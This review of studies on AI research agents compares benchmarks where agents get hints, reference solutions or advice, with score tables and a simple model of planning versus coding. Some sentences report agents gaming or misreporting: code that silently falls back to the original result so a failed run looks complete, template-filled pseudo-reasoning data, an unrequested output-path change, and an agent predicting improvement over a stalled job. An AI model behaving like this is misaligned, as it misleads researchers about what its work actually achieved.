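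The step-by-step hint did make a large difference on one task, an extension of a paper about translating programs between languages. No model in aider solved it without hints or with the location hint, but with the full steps the average success rate was 54%. GPT-5's code ran in every attempt at all three levels, but it gave the right result only when GPT-5 had the steps. This is what we would expect if the agent could write code that runs but had misunderstood part of the procedure.

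No agent solved either of two other tasks at any hint level, in 210 attempts on each. One of these tasks extends *Reasoning or Reciting*, a paper about whether models reason or repeat what they have memorized. The three strongest models in OpenHands made 15 attempts at it with the step-by-step hint, and their code ran but was marked wrong every time. The task may be hard, the hint may omit a necessary detail, or the scoring may reject valid solutions, as it often did in SciCode. The hinted runs therefore don't confirm that an agent can solve either task. If both tasks are faulty, the highest possible score is 83%.

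### Code that crashes and code that gives wrong results

Edwards and colleagues divide failures into explicit errors, where the code does not run to completion, and implicit errors, where it runs but its results don't match the reference solution. The following breakdown, based on the published rates, covers the two strongest agents in the main experiment, both in OpenHands. Figures are percentages of attempts and may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

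| Model | Hint | Correct | Ran, wrong result | Did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | 33 | 35 | 32 |
| | Location | 43 | 25 | 32 |
| | Step-by-step | 43 | 35 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | None | 27 | 35 | 38 |
| | Location | 37 | 27 | 37 |
| | Step-by-step | 43 | 27 | 30 |

The location hint raised the share of correct results without making the code run noticeably more often. The step-by-step hint made more of the programs run without crashing, which led to more correct results for GPT-5 but more wrong results for Claude 4 Sonnet. That hint reduced Claude 4 Sonnet's crashes by about a third, an effect that would have been missed if only final success had been recorded.

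Explicit errors are easy to detect from the logs. Python value errors, such as those caused by an invalid setting, were among the most common. Weaker agents often submitted no changes. DeepSeek-R1 in aider produced 111 empty patches in 180 attempts, often after very long reasoning that led to no code.

Implicit errors took more work to diagnose, so Edwards and colleagues examined them only for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 in OpenHands. Faulty logic was about twice as common as a wrong value, such as an incorrect setting or file path. Of the errors they rated for difficulty, 16 needed a small local fix, four needed changes to the logic in one place, and four needed a broader revision. But even the experts who wrote the reference solutions sometimes struggled to find the cause.

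Some of these programs failed without crashing. On a sentence-parsing task, both models misused a class from a language-processing library, which raised an error. Their code caught the error and fell back on the parse from the original paper, so the program finished normally without carrying out the extension. Other failures came from unrequested changes. On one task, GPT-5 changed the path of an output file, and the scoring program could no longer find the results.

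Edwards and colleagues warn that implicit errors, where code runs but gives a wrong result, become more common as models improve. Without hints, these errors occurred in 18% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts in OpenHands and 35% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Much of that increase is because more of the newer model's code runs. Among programs that ran, the share with wrong results rose less, from 41% to 51%. The practical risk remains, because a researcher with a new experiment has no reference solution to check against.

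### Hints about the idea and hints about the code

A hint about the idea gives the agent something to try, such as replacing invented words with familiar ones, and would be just as useful to someone programming the experiment from scratch. A hint about the code, such as a function's name or the order in which to make edits, is useful only for a particular program. The speedrun hints mostly described ideas, whereas in RExBench the instruction contains the idea and the hints are about the code.

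The gain in RExBench therefore provides very little evidence about whether an agent can choose a good research direction. All agents receive the same instruction, so better judgment about what to study would not raise an agent's score.

The instructions also specify much of the operationalization, whereas ASI-Bench removes it in stages. The scoring method forced the experts to remove most of the choices, because an agent that chose a reasonable but different word list would get different numbers and fail. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that real researchers rarely get such clear instructions. RExBench doesn't measure how well an agent can work out the details by trial and error, as a doctoral student might have to after hearing only "How about we try X this time?" from a supervisor.

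The earlier model of *p* and *q* still applies if *p* is the chance of locating and specifying the right changes, given the idea, and *q* is the chance of coding them correctly. Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands scored 0.33 unaided and 0.43 with hints, which puts *p* at 0.77 and *q* at 0.43, so coding looks like the larger problem. In a separate analysis that supports this, Edwards and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often on tasks whose reference solutions changed more lines of code, while the number of files in the codebase made no significant difference.

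However, the agents had to write their code without running it. Edwards and colleagues found that many attempts failed because of small mistakes, such as a wrong file path, and they recommend letting agents test short pieces of code. *q* is therefore probably lower here than it would be if the same models had ordinary programming tools.

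## When the reference solution lowered the score: InnovatorBench

RExBench gave every agent the research idea and varied the help with the code. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu et al., 2025) withheld the idea behind each published paper, then gave the agent the solution in a second experiment. With the solution, the agent's average score fell by more than 40%.

### Twenty tasks with the main idea removed

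The benchmark has 20 tasks from 14 papers on language models. For each task, Wu and colleagues took the paper's code, removed the part that implements its main new idea, and kept the rest working. The agent receives this code along with data, trained models and a description of the goal. On most tasks it has 24 or 48 hours and eight large GPUs.

One task comes from DAPO, a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning. The agent must modify an existing algorithm, GRPO, so that the model's outputs don't become too predictable early in training. The agent may change only the part of one file that computes the training loss. The score combines the trained model's accuracy on math problems with a measure of how varied its outputs are.

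Each task has its own formula for converting results into points, with the baseline near 0 and the reference solution near 80. An agent can score above 80 by outperforming the reference solution. It can submit work for evaluation three times before its final submission, but only the final one counts, even if an earlier one was better.

Each task also has a hint, which Wu and colleagues describe as the ground-truth solution. They say an experienced researcher who follows it can gain about 80% of the score. The main experiment compared four models without hints, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average score. Wu and colleagues then reran Claude Sonnet 4 with the hint immediately after the task description.

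### Where the score rose and fell

The tasks cover six kinds of work. Data construction means finding or generating a training dataset, filtering means selecting the best examples from one, and augmentation means enriching one, for example by adding worked reasoning. Loss design changes the quantity a model minimizes during training. Reward design changes how reinforcement learning grades a model's outputs. Scaffold construction means building a scaffold for another model. The table shows average final scores.

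| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Without hint | With hint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 4 | 25.47 | 15.21 | −10.26 |
| Data filtering | 3 | 30.89 | 16.87 | −14.02 |
| Data augmentation | 5 | 22.73 | 1.00 | −21.73 |
| Loss design | 3 | 12.98 | 22.65 | +9.67 |
| Reward design | 2 | 11.56 | 15.06 | +3.50 |
| Scaffold construction | 3 | 36.63 | 21.04 | −15.59 |
| Weighted average | 20 | 24.01 | 13.88 | −10.13 |

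The hint raised the score on six tasks, lowered it on nine and left it at zero on five. The next table lists the four largest falls and the two largest rises, with the length of each run.

| Task | Score without hint | Score with hint | Hours without hint | Hours with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create training data about changing mental states | 86.34 | 5.00 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| Select 800 mathematics problems from 10,000 | 81.37 | 29.49 | 11.5 | 14.1 |
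| Build an English–Tamil medical dataset | 39.35 | 8.68 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Enrich science questions with reasoning | 27.33 | 0.00 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Modify GRPO | 4.50 | 29.37 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| Build a medical question dataset | 26.09 | 37.10 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

About a fifth of the average drop comes from scoring only each run's last submission. If each run's best submission counted instead, the hint would lower the average score from 24.54 to 16.67. On one scaffold task, the agent's best submission scored 20 with or without the hint, but its final submission scored 16.67 without the hint and 0 with it.

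### Why a correct solution could do harm

Wu and colleagues argue that the hint raises scores on loss and reward design because the agent no longer has to invent a method that suits the data and the original algorithm. It only has to reproduce a known one. On data tasks, they argue, the hint lowers scores because the agent tries to copy the reference solution exactly and makes small errors in the training and inference scripts that ruin the result. Without the hint, it would have used a simpler method that it could code.

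The scoring helps explain why a simple method can do well on data tasks. Wu and colleagues note that these tasks tolerate some noise, and that an agent can score fairly well in data construction just by finding data on the right topic. A small mistake in a loss or reward function, however, can make training collapse. An agent that abandons its own method can therefore lose more points on a data task than on a loss-design task.

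Wu and colleagues attribute the weak coding that made the supplied solutions backfire to several failures in the agents' logs, although they don't say whether any of these occurred in a run with the hint. In one run, an agent had 21 hours left and training needed about 10, but it stopped the training to look for something faster. In another, an agent started an inference job on one GPU and, 55 steps later, apparently without accounting for it, launched a training job that needed every GPU and ran out of memory. Agents also ran large inference jobs with the Transformers library instead of vLLM, which is faster and better suited to the work. Methods that depend on long training runs or a lot of generated text give agents more chances to make such mistakes.

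In the logs, agents that failed to generate worked reasoning with vLLM also often fell back on a simpler method, filling a stock template with each question and answer. The result had the form of reasoning but almost no content. Wu and colleagues had already made the augmentation tasks easier by adding scripts, because even the most advanced model they tried could not generate and save the training data correctly. The hint also lowered scores most on the augmentation tasks, which fits their explanation.

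### Why the model of *p* and *q* does not allow a negative gain

The model of *p* and *q* can't describe this result, because InnovatorBench's averages would make *p* equal to 24.01/13.88, or 1.73. The model uses the same *q* for every workable plan and treats all workable plans as equally valuable.

A better description gives each method its own value and its own chance of success. Suppose that the agent's own method earns *v*ₐ points when it works and that the agent implements it successfully with chance *q*ₐ. The reference solution earns *v*ᵣ points, and the agent implements it with chance *q*ᵣ. Then

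gain from the plan = *q*ᵣ*v*ᵣ − *q*ₐ*v*ₐ.

Suppose an agent's own method is worth 30 points and works 80% of the time, for an average of 24. The reference solution is worth 80 points, but the agent can make it work only 15% of the time, for an average of 12. Giving the agent the reference solution therefore lowers its average by 12 points. To break even, it would have to implement that solution successfully 30% of the time. If its own method had been worth only 5 points, the reference solution would have raised its average by 8 points, even with the same 15% success rate. Whether the reference solution helps therefore depends partly on how well the agent does with its own method.

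The agent also doesn't have to use the reference solution. An agent with good judgment about its own coding could decide that the method was too difficult and choose a simpler one, or try the reference solution first and fall back if it failed. A negative gain therefore suggests poor judgment as well as weak implementation. Planning includes choosing a method that the agent can carry out, and a hint that names the best method in general doesn't help with that choice.

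### How strong the evidence is

The first two tasks in the table above account for about two-thirds of the fall in the average score. Without them, the average falls only from 17.4 to 13.5. The unaided agent had scored above 80 on both tasks, so it had already matched or beaten the reference solution. A hint describing that solution could hardly raise the agent's score, but it could lower it a lot.

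Chance may also have exaggerated those two falls. Wu and colleagues give a single score for each task in each condition. Without hints, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.34 on the mental-states task, while the other three models scored 5, 5 and 0. If Claude's run was lucky, a second run would probably have scored lower even without a hint. Across all 20 tasks, the average fall is 10.1 points with a standard error of about 5.3, so it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

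The evidence for each type of task is weaker still. The rise in loss design comes almost entirely from the GRPO task, and the rise in reward design comes from one task, because the other scored zero both times. These results don't establish that hints help on exploratory work in general. The GRPO task also confines the agent to a small part of one file and supplies the training script, whereas an agent on a data task may have to build much of the process itself. The hint may have helped with GRPO because there was little code to write, rather than because the task needed more exploration.

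Wu and colleagues' explanation fits scaffold construction less well. The average score on these tasks fell by more than 15 points with the hint, although Wu and colleagues compare them to simple software engineering and none requires training a model. GPT-5 scored 60.07 on them without hints, which they attribute to careful programming, such as retrying after a timeout and enforcing a strict output format. A description of the paper's method might leave out such precautions, but that wouldn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with the hint than without it.

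The run times suggest that the hint also changed how long the agent kept working. With the hint, it worked longer on five of the six tasks where its score rose, and for less time on six of the nine where its score fell. On the mental-states task, it stopped after 40 minutes of a possible 48 hours. It may have mistaken a faulty copy of the reference solution for a finished one, or it may have given up. Comparing the logs of the two runs would help settle this, but Wu and colleagues don't report doing so.

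Wu and colleagues' diagram of the benchmark mentions a score penalty for viewing a hint, but they don't say whether they applied it in this experiment. They probably didn't. With the hint, the agent scored exactly 5.00 on the mental-states task, the same as two of the other models scored without one. That match would be an unlikely coincidence if they had deducted points.

The low score with the hint is firmer evidence than the drop from the score without it. Given the reference solution as a hint, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 13.88 on a scale where that solution earns about 80. Even in loss design, where the hint helped most, it averaged 22.65. Noise in a few tasks can't explain a gap this large, so knowing the method was far from enough for this agent.

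The result may not hold for newer models. Wu and colleagues tested hints only on Claude Sonnet 4, which was released in May 2025. A model that writes more reliable code would have a higher *q*ᵣ, which could make the gain positive even if the model were no worse at choosing its own methods.

### The ResearchGym benchmark

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) also removed the central method from published papers and tested an agent that received a description of it. (This project is separate from Wu and colleagues' software platform of the same name.) Their benchmark has five tasks from 2025 conference papers, divided into 39 sub-tasks, and each task runs on a single GPU. The main agent used GPT-5, with limits of 12 hours and $10 in model costs. It ran three times on each task without a hint and beat the strongest baseline in the supplied code in only one of those 15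 runs.

The hint was much less detailed than InnovatorBench's. It described only the core idea of the withheld method, with no code, settings or implementation details, so the agent still had to work out most of the procedure itself. The table gives scores on each task's primary sub-task as a fraction of the withheld method's score.

| Task | Average of three unaided runs | Best unaided run | One run with the hint |
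|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Materials tokenization | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Cross-modal retrieval | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Time-series explanation | 0.64 | 1.07 | No valid result |
| Replay buffers | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Average, counting no result as 0 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution limits the agent more than ideas do, because it did poorly even with a proven idea. Their discussion of continual learning compares the hinted run with the best unaided run, which puts the hint at a disadvantage, since one attempt will usually score below the best of three. The hint produced a gain of 0.14 over the average unaided run. The share of sub-tasks with valid results also rose, from 26.5% to 56.2%. Both gains are uncertain, though, because each task had only one hinted run and results vary widely between runs. The three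 unaided runs on continual learning reached 93%, 21% and 4% of the baseline's accuracy.

These fractions also make the hinted agent look more successful than it was. On continual learning, the baseline in the supplied code reaches 0.99, so a score of 0.89 is worse than running that baseline unchanged. None of the five hinted runs beat its baseline, which is better evidence for Garikaparthi and colleagues' conclusion than the comparison with the best unaided run.

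On materials tokenization, which concerns how a language model splits chemical names into pieces, the hinted agent's large gain came from completing more of the work. The primary sub-task uses two datasets, and the hinted agent scored 75.7 and 67.5 on them. Separate unaided runs scored higher, with 82.3 on the first and 83.3 on the second, but none produced results on both, which probably explains why even the best unaided run received only 0.49. The hint called for a trained detector of material names, but the agent took the easier approach of adding chemical terms directly to the model's vocabulary. Simplifying the method this way avoided the problem that Wu and colleagues describe, although the agent's results were still below the baselines.

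Continual learning means training a model on a series of tasks without letting it forget the earlier ones. After reading the logs of the unaided runs, Garikaparthi and colleagues concluded that the agent's main obstacle on this task was a lack of ideas, because all three runs combined the same familiar techniques. The hint supplied the missing idea, and the agent followed it closely but scored no higher than in its best unaided run, where it had succeeded by fixing a numerical problem in its code. The unaided task description also recommended the general family of techniques behind the withheld method, so the agent already had part of the idea and the hint added less.

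The replay-buffer task is the best-documented case in which the agent understood the supplied reference solution but couldn't make it work. The solution trains a generator to produce artificial experience for a reinforcement-learning agent. GPT-5 described the method accurately in its written plan, but its generator never produced any data, and the store for artificial experience was empty at every checkpoint. GPT-5 kept monitoring a stalled job and predicting better results. Its final score was 71, compared with an average of 580 for the unaided runs and 4,102 for the reference solution. This result is consistent with Wu and colleagues' explanation, although the unaided scores on this task also varied widely.

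The only unaided run to beat its baseline was on time-series explanation, which involves identifying the parts of a data series that led to a model's prediction. It also beat the paper's withheld method, scoring 0.589 against 0.463 on one of the task's two main measures. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe the agent's approach as new and complementary to the paper's. A hint based on the paper's method could therefore have steered the agent away from a better one.

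## Ideas from people and from other models in machine-learning competitions

InnovatorBench and ResearchGym took their hints from published papers. Competitions offer more sources of ideas. Successful entrants often write reports on their methods, and other language models can also propose methods. An experimenter can keep the implementing agent the same, change the source of the idea, and compare the scores.

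### Own, human and generated ideas on MLRC-Bench

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on seven competitions from machine-learning conferences. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, implemented the ideas using MLAB, a scaffold that alternates between reasoning and actions such as editing files and running scripts. On most tasks, each attempt was limited to 50 steps and five hours.

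In the unaided condition, the agent had to find its own method. For the human condition, Zhang and colleagues extracted ideas from leading papers and the reports of top entrants. For the last condition, they used Chain-of-Ideas running on o1, a stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o. Chain-of-Ideas arranges related papers in a progressive sequence and proposes new ideas based on it.

A score of 0 matches the starter code and 100 matches the top human entry. The table gives the best of eight attempts.

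| Task | Own ideas | Human ideas | Chain-of-Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict rainfall from satellite images | 47.5 | 12.3 | 39.4 |
| Make a model forget some training data | −18.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Recover hidden triggers in a code model | 10.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Recommend a shopper's next product | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Merge several language models | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Locate actions in videos | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
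| Classify images from a few examples | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Average | 5.4 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

Human ideas did not help reliably. They raised the score on three tasks and lowered it on three, and the average gain was −1.9 points. That average depends heavily on the rainfall prediction task, without which the agent would average −1.6 with its own ideas and 2.1 with human ones. Chain-of-Ideas had the highest average, although it beat the agent's own ideas on only two tasks.

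The low scores are stronger evidence than the ranking. Even with ideas from top entrants, GPT-4o closed only 3.5% of the gap between the starter code's score and the best human entry's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble both generating good ideas and implementing them.

They suggest that GPT-4o did well on the rainfall task because similar solutions, such as variants of a standard image-processing network called U-Net, are easy to find online. If so, the agent already knew a method it could code, and the human idea may have led it to try a harder one, as seems to have happened on InnovatorBench's data tasks.

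Zhang and colleagues also counted an attempt as a success if it closed at least 5% of the gap to the top human entry, then estimated the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts. Human ideas raised this chance more than generated ones did. The table shows why the two measures give different results. The agent passed the 5% threshold on two tasks with its own ideas and on three with human ideas. Its best result, on rainfall, fell from 47.5 with its own ideas to 12.3 with human ideas, but this doesn't affect the count because both scores pass the threshold.

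GPT-4o is now an old model, and the comparisons of human ideas with those of 2026 agents come from alignment research rather than competitions.

### Varying the range of ideas

An agent scored on the best of eight attempts benefits from variety. Without a supplied idea, it can try a different method each time. A supplied idea makes the attempts more alike, so the best score can fall even if that idea is better than the agent's typical one.

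In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety in an agent's ideas without supplying any themselves. They used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past contests from the data-science competition site Kaggle. Their controlled experiment ran DeepSeek-R1 in two scaffolds on 22 of these contests, with ten runs per contest.

Both scaffolds begin with up to five initial ideas, then search for improvements. To encourage variety, their usual prompts include the model's earlier ideas, instruct it to consider different aspects of the solution, and call for a simple idea first, then moderate ones, then advanced ones. For the low-variety condition, Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed the request for variety and the rising levels of complexity, and told the model to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones.

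The change made the initial ideas less varied, as intended. They used no more than two kinds of machine-learning model on 40% of tasks under the usual prompts and on 70% in the low-variety condition. The medal rate, the percentage of attempts that would have earned a Kaggle medal, fell by 6.9 percentage points in one scaffold and 8.4 in the other.

About half of that fall came from two text normalization contests. The low-variety agents kept trying to use the language model T5, failed to make it work, and ran out of time. Agents with the usual prompts sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to fall back on, so their weak implementation hurt them less.

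For example, suppose an agent has an even chance of being able to implement any given method. The chance that all five of its ideas fail is 1 in 32 if they use unrelated methods, but 1 in 2 if they all use the same method.

However, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of variety in ideas. The usual prompts ask for a simple first idea, which the agent can probably code. Removing that request could reduce the number of working solutions even if the ideas remained just as varied. Audran-Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt may have had side effects, and they recommend that future tests use separate models for ideas and implementation.

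They also analysed 11,000 runs by agents using six other models. They measured variety with Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of initial ideas that use architecture *i*. *H* is 0 if every idea uses the same architecture and 2 if the ideas divide equally among four. Agents with higher entropy won more medals. But the runs formed two clusters, one of stronger models and one of weaker models, so the stronger models may have won more medals because they were better at coding.

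*FML-bench* (2026), by contrast, found no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance in a comparison of six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. Agents did better when they improved quickly at the start and kept exploring in a consistent direction. Broad search tended to work better only where improvements were rare. The comparison did not manipulate diversity, and six agents are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

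MLRC-Bench provides little evidence that variety of ideas explains its results. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between trying one generated idea eight times, two ideas four times each, and four ideas twice each.

### Two idea generators with the same implementer

A comparison of ideas can be biased even when the same implementer carries out all of them, because some ideas suit one implementer better than another. Si and colleagues showed this on a second task, improving the GRPO algorithm for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas produced a valid result when Sonnet implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. An experiment with GPT-5 as the only implementer would have made Sonnet's ideas look much less practical.

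*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to compare two idea generators. The AI Scientist-v2 proposes ideas and tests them by experiment. CAR, the paper's own system, builds a graph of the problems, methods and findings in related papers and develops a proposal by adding concepts and links to the graph. The AI Scientist-v2's executor implemented the ideas from both systems.

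On eight FML-bench tasks, the average improvement was 0.167 with CAR's ideas and 0.160 with the AI Scientist-v2's. On nine biomedical tasks, the average score was 0.810 with CAR's ideas, 0.806 with the AI Scientist-v2's and 0.821 for human reference solutions. CAR's ideas scored higher on 11 of the 17 tasks, lower on five and the same on one. If the two sources were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a fifth of the time. Yu and colleagues emphasize the larger gaps in win rate, such as 75.0% against 56.2% on FML-bench, but those rates count wins over every system in the comparison, not only wins over each other. The biomedical scores are provisional because the benchmark's organizers have since rebuilt six of its tasks.

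Yu and colleagues could not find CAR's proposed mechanism in the saved code for one FML-bench task, so the score on that task does not measure how well the idea works.

### Asking for advice during the task

In all these comparisons, the agent had an idea to work from before it wrote any code. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent request an idea at any point. (Yunxiang Zhang is the first author of both this study and MLRC-Bench.) In their system, MLE-Ideator, an Implementer writes and runs the code, and an Ideator only gives advice.

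The Implementer asks for help through a dedicated action. It states the problem in a sentence, lists what it has tried and describes what success would look like. The Ideator receives this request along with a record of the Implementer's work, including code, logs and scores. It replies in three parts:

- a judgment on whether to keep refining the current approach or return to an earlier one
- a single next action
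- a short reason for taking it

The action can be a block of code, so the advice is not always high-level and sometimes includes part of the operationalization and implementation.

Zhang and colleagues used 51 MLE-bench contests of low or medium complexity, excluding the most complex ones, where agents rarely produced a valid submission. Each run lasted up to 50 steps or one hour. A score of 0 matches the worst human entry on the contest's leaderboard, and 100 matches the best. Qwen3-8B is a small open model.

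| Implementer | Ideator | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.5 | 60.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B, trained to advise | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 25.4 | 25.9 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.0 | 28.3 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 25.2 | 25.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B, trained to advise | 29.8 | 30.1 |

With Sonnet as the Implementer, adding a second copy of Sonnet as the Ideator raised the average by 7.9 points. The second copy added no new knowledge, so the gain must come from how the system used the model, such as by making it stop and review its work.

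Part of the gain came from continuing to work. On 22 low-complexity contests, Zhang and colleagues replaced the Ideator with fixed replies. The Implementer averaged 69.7 alone and 68.7 when every reply said there were no suggestions. When every reply told it to keep improving its solution, the average rose to 75.0. With real advice from Sonnet, it reached 80.1. Zhang and colleagues call the effect of the vague reply small, but it accounts for about half of the 10.4-point gain. An agent that stops at its first valid solution benefits from any reason to continue. Without this control, the whole gain would seem to come from better ideas.

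Good advice helped a stronger implementer more. Sonnet's advice raised its own average by 7.9 points but Qwen's by only 2.6. This fits the RExBench results, where the weakest agents gained little from hints.

### Training a model to give useful advice

To train the small Ideator, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,000 moments when an Implementer had asked for help in ten separate contests. For each moment, Qwen3-8B proposed eight replies, and an Implementer tried to carry out each valid reply in a single step. A reply earned 1 point if the score improved, 0 if it didn't or the code failed, and −1 if the reply broke the required format. Reinforcement learning then made higher-scoring replies more likely.

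This reward favours ideas that the Implementer can carry out as well as ideas that are good in principle. InnovatorBench's hints did not reflect that distinction. Training shifted the Ideator's advice away from model architecture and model training and towards the data. The share of suggestions about feature engineering (creating more informative inputs for a model) rose from 13.4% to 20.9%. Across the three Ideators, 64.6% of such suggestions improved the score, compared with 48.3% of suggestions to adjust settings.

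As an Ideator, the trained model had a higher best-of-three score than Sonnet when Sonnet implemented the ideas (63.1 against 60.9), but their average scores were almost identical. When Qwen implemented the ideas, the trained model scored higher on both measures.

Si and colleagues had less success with a similar reward. Their training raised the average quality of a model's ideas but not that of the best ones, because the model settled on a few simple changes that were easy to code. MLE-Ideator may have avoided this because its requests came with different histories, drawn from ten contests, so no single suggestion would have worked for all of them.

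### What the timing of an idea changes

An idea supplied before work starts is a fixed plan, and its writer has to guess what the agent will find difficult. MLE-Ideator's Implementer seldom asked for help in its first 12 steps but asked much more often after its first submission. By then, the Ideator could see what had gone wrong, so its reply could include a diagnosis as well as an idea.

In one contest, the agent had to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. It reported that each numerical input contributed only 1–1.5% to its model's predictions. The Ideator suggested combining these inputs into more informative ones, such as the ratio of a user's net votes to total votes, and accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.64. An expert could have proposed the same ratio in advance, but would not have known that the numerical inputs contributed so little.

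Late advice is also less risky, because an agent can return to its earlier program if the advice lowers its score. When the Ideator suggested new settings for a program that identifies whales in photographs, for example, the score fell from 0.30 to 0.21. An agent that is given a plan at the start and fails with it may have nothing to submit.

In the invented example used to explain InnovatorBench's result, supplying an 80-point reference solution at the start lowered the average by 12 points, because the agent could make it work only 15% of the time. Suppose instead that the agent already has its own 30-point method working when it receives the reference solution, and that it keeps the old program if the new one fails. The expected gain is then

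0.15 × (80 − 30) = 7.5 points.

The idea and the agent's coding ability are the same in both cases, but the gain changes from negative to positive. This assumes the agent has enough time left to try the new method.

A gain from late advice is therefore a poor measure of how badly the agent plans, because the adviser may also have found a fault, written some of the code or kept the agent from stopping too soon. The same applies to gains from ASI-Bench's simulated researchers, who answer an agent's questions during a task. An experimenter could measure the effect of timing directly by taking a suggestion that helped partway through one run and giving it at the start of another. If it helped only when given partway through, the agent's main difficulty would not be a lack of ideas.

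## Expert solution write-ups in competitive programming

Many things besides a bad plan or bad code can lower a research agent's score, including noisy measurements, faulty hints and time limits. Programming contests avoid most of these. A contest problem requires a short program that gives the right answer for every valid input within fixed limits on running time and memory. After the contest, the organizers often publish an editorial that explains in prose the algorithm that solves the problem. An experimenter can give a model the editorial as a plan and check the model's code with the contest's hidden tests. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Idea First, Code Later* with 19 language models on 83 problems.

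### Coding directly, from one's own editorial and from an expert's

In the first condition, the model writes a C++ program from the problem statement alone. In the second, it writes its own editorial, then receives that editorial along with the problem and writes the program. In the third, it receives an editorial by the person who set or tested the problem. Each model had one attempt per problem in each condition and couldn't run its code, so the experiment tested language models answering a prompt rather than research agents. The SciTaRC experiment on scientific tables compared the same three conditions.

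Thirty-four of the 83 problems come from midterm contests in a course at the National University of Singapore, and the other 49 come from Asian rounds of the ICPC, an international contest for university teams. Hadhoud and colleagues avoided contests hosted on the major public platforms, whose problems and solutions the models are more likely to have memorized. The editorials for the course problems had never been public.

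One course problem shows how much an editorial decides. Computing and arts students sit in a line of 2*N* seats, divided into *N* adjacent pairs. A student can move only into a neighbouring empty seat, so the order of the students never changes. The program must find an arrangement in which every computing student shares a pair of seats with an arts student. The expert's editorial defines dp[*i*] as the smallest number of pairs that can hold the first *i* students. It is the smaller of two values:

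- dp[*i* − 2] + 1, if students *i* − 1 and *i* can share a pair
- dp[*i* − 1] + 1, if student *i* is an arts student, who may sit alone

An arrangement exists if the value for the whole line is at most *N*. The coder still has to set the starting values and retrace the choices to print the arrangement.

Neither GPT-5 nor DeepSeek-R1 found this algorithm when writing its own editorial. R1's editorial incorrectly allowed students to move anywhere. GPT-5's paired unlike neighbours from left to right, which can waste seats. If four students sit in the order arts, arts, computing, arts, that rule pairs the second with the third and leaves an arts student at each end, so the line takes three pairs of seats when two are enough.

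### How much the expert's editorial added

The table shows the percentage of problems that each of several models solved, followed by averages over all 19 models. Difficulty is based on how many human teams solved each problem in the original contest.

| Model or group of problems | Coding directly | Own editorial | Expert editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 83.1 |
| o3 | 51.8 | 45.8 | 63.9 |
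| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 45.8 | 72.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0 | 31.3 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9 | 45.8 | 43.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 19.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| All 19 models, all problems | 23.2 | 23.1 | 37.7 |
| All 19 models, easiest third | 41.3 | 43.1 | 59.9 |
| All 19 models, middle third | 22.2 | 21.6 | 39.1 |
| All 19 models, hardest third | 8.0 | 6.5 | 16.5 |

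Having models write their own editorial before coding made no difference to the solve rate on average, while giving them the expert's editorial raised it by about 14.5 points. All 19 models solved more problems with the expert's editorial than by coding directly, and all but DeepSeek-R1 solved more with it than with their own. The gain therefore comes from something in the expert's editorials, not simply from having a plan to read.

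The models' own editorials produced an average change of zero, but the effect varied widely between models. Eight improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same, with changes from −9.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B to +16.9 for DeepSeek-R1. Part of the harm may come from the prompt, which instructed the model to follow the editorial exactly and so ruled out correcting flaws in the plan while coding. Several of the models also reason at length before they answer, so "coding directly" already includes some planning.

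An earlier paper, *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), found a similar result when it tested the same three conditions on 200 problems from AtCoder, a public contest site. The models' own editorials did not significantly improve their scores. The official editorials helped much more, but the models still failed on difficult problems. On the harder problems, DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, had similar scores once both were given the official editorial, so the difference in their unaided scores seems to come from finding the algorithm rather than coding it.

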